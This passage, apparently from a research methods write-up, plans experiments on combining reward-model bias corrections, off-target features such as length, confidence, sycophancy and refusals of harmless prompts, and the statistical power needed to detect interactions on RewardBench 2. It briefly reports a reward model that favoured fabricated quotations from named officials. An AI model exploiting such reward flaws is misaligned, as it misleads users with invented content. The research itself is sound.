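Suppose halving correction X gives a better policy than no correction, but no strength of correction Y helps. This would mean that X was too strong, and would suggest that Y removes something useful. Varying both strengths together would also show whether two corrections that each work best at full strength alone need to be weaker when combined, as with the two correlated rewards that Moskovitz and colleagues tuned.

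Testing two corrections at three strengths each (none, half and full) gives nine combinations. With five seeds, that means 45 reward models, and with two reference policies it means 90 optimised policies. The reference policies should come from different model families, because the outcome can depend on the policy. Training all 90 would take a lot of compute, so researchers can start with best-of-N selection, which takes less. They can draw 64 answers per prompt from each reference policy once and have all 45 reward models score them, then use reinforcement learning only for the combinations that look harmful.

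Researchers should decide which off-target features to measure before looking at any results, so that they don't report only the ones that changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Earlier results suggest also measuring hedging, formatting and refusals of harmless prompts. A list drawn up by hand will still miss some features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit which found that the reward model from their GRPO experiment favoured made-up quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words, both of which a language-model judge disliked.

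Researchers should measure quality in more than one way, including accuracy on open questions, and any judge should be independent of the reward model. They should report results separately for each category, and for harmful and harmless safety prompts. They should also run each comparison with the scores rescaled to their original spread. Otherwise, a joint correction may look harmful only because it shrinks the scores and so weakens training.

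The researchers can also test the mechanism directly by regressing the reward model's scores on length, confidence and the other features within each prompt, using the optimised policies' own answers. If the coefficient on confidence grows after a length correction, the reward model has come to rely more on confidence. If the policy's answers become more confident but the coefficient stays the same, the shift comes from correlations between features, as in the linear model.

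### How many prompts and training runs?

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four results. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts, so at 85% accuracy the standard error is 1.7 points. If the four results are independent, the standard error of the interaction is twice that, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval extends 6.6 points on either side of the estimate, so the −4-point interaction in the example could easily be due to chance.

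The next table repeats the calculation for five of the benchmark's six domains, using the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained. It leaves out the Ties domain, which has a different scoring rule.

| Domain | Prompts | Accuracy (%) | Standard error, one result | Standard error, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
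| Mathematics | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

On mathematics, an interaction would have to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point at 85% accuracy would take 5,100 independent prompts in each category.

Fortunately, the results aren't independent, because all four reward models are tested on the same prompts and mostly get the same ones right. The researchers can calculate the interaction for each prompt, scoring 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and then average. A prompt contributes zero if all four models get it right, if all four get it wrong, or if one correction has the same effect with or without the other, so only the remaining prompts add noise.

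Suppose the interaction is +1 on 5% of the 450 safety prompts, −1 on another 5% and zero on the rest. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.10/450}$, or 1.5 points, less than half what it would be if the models' results were independent. If the results of every pair of models have a correlation of $c$ across prompts, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-c}$. In the example, $c$ is about 0.8. Readers can't do this calculation from average accuracies alone, so a study should release the result for every prompt.

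Pairing prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$ and each combination has $k$ independent seeds, this variation adds a standard error of $2s/\sqrt{k}$ to the interaction. With $s = 1$ point and five seeds, that is 0.9 points, which combines with the 1.5 points from the prompts to give a total standard error of about 1.7. Some results vary much more. In the data reweighting study by Wang and colleagues, Easy accuracy on harmless safety prompts fell by 44.1 ± 4.0 points. If $s$ were 4 points, five seeds would leave a standard error of 3.6 points however many prompts the benchmark had.

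Accuracy near 100% causes a different problem because it leaves too little room for two corrections to both deliver their full gains. Suppose each correction alone raises accuracy from 90% to 95% and the two together raise it to 97.5%. The interaction is −2.5 points, even though each correction halves the errors whether or not the other is present. Either correction alone raises the odds of being correct from 9 to 19. If each multiplied the odds by the same factor when combined, the two together would raise them to about 40, close to the actual 39. A study should therefore report interactions in both percentage points and odds.

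These calculations also apply to the joint test by Fein and colleagues, who nulled four biases together and compared the resulting change with the sum of the changes from nulling each separately. That comparison combines six accuracy results, with the uncorrected model's result counted three times. On the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2, at about 80% accuracy, its standard error would be 3.5 points if the results were independent and 1.6 points if their correlation were 0.8. The interactions they found ranged from −1.2 to +1.5 points, well within that noise. But nulling changes few rankings, so the true correlation may be higher. At 0.95, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the largest interaction would be close to statistical significance.
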